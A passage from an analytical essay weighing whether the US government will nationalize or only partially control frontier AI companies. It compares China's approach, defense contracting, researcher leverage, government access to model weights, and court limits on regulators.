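China's experience suggests that partial control can last a long time, but the United States could not easily copy it. Beijing's approach works partly because Chinese companies have much less room to refuse than American ones, which can sue the government, as Anthropic did, and sometimes win. The Chinese approach also has a weakness, because the state could gradually impose so many demands that companies fall behind, even if no one decides to take them over.

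When one government tightens control over its AI companies, the other may do the same. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese analysts see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security, while American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized already. If each government concludes that it faces a rival state's weapons program, S rises for both, even if the technology has not changed.

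### Reasons the state may stop short of ownership

The Cairo Review expects the American companies to remain private but operate much like defense contractors, with clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to give the government priority in a crisis. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic and consider light oversight untenable. Their argument against leaving the companies mostly alone is strong, but it is weaker against licensing and inspection, which would already give the state much of what it would seek from a takeover.

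Washington has relied on private arms makers for decades without buying them, which gives some reason to think partial control of AI companies can last. But the government is the main customer for the arms makers' fighter jets, and these companies need its approval to sell abroad. AI companies have hundreds of millions of private customers, so they depend less on the government's money and can do more without its consent.

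The consequences of control also deter officials from measures short of a takeover. At the end of June 2026, when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both still unavailable to the public, Mowshowitz predicted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the White House would let them through after some delay because blocking them would be too painful, and it did so within days.

Researchers could make a takeover fail by leaving, but it is hard to know how many would. Mowshowitz reports that 600 employees at Google DeepMind signed a letter opposing the terms of a Pentagon contract. Google signed the contract anyway, and the employees did not strike or quit over it. A takeover would affect researchers more than that contract did, because it could put them on federal pay scales and require them to get security clearances. But their leverage would shrink as AI took over more of their work.

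A government might be satisfied with access to models, without owning the companies that make them. Grogan argues that a state with its own copy of a model's weights can adapt the model and run it on secret networks, and no company can withdraw it. He thinks open-weight models could serve this purpose because they have caught up with the best closed ones, but they are still some months behind. If research moved four times as fast, a three-month-old copy would be as outdated as a year-old copy is now, so the government would need continual access to new models. It is not clear how much access would be enough, because the NSA's requests have grown from testing certain models before release, to access to all models, to a first look at research findings.

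The law could make partial control last longer by giving officials adequate powers short of seizure. Mowshowitz argues that when a government loses one tool, it uses whatever is left. For example, if courts decided that people's use of a language model was protected speech, he expects officials would instead stop companies from training the most capable models.

Congress would have trouble protecting a new regulator from politics, though. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of agencies that regulate and enforce the law, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. An AI commission could therefore push companies toward state control under one president and leave them alone under the next. Congress can still write deadlines, standards of evidence and court review into the law that would bind the commission whoever appointed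 its members.
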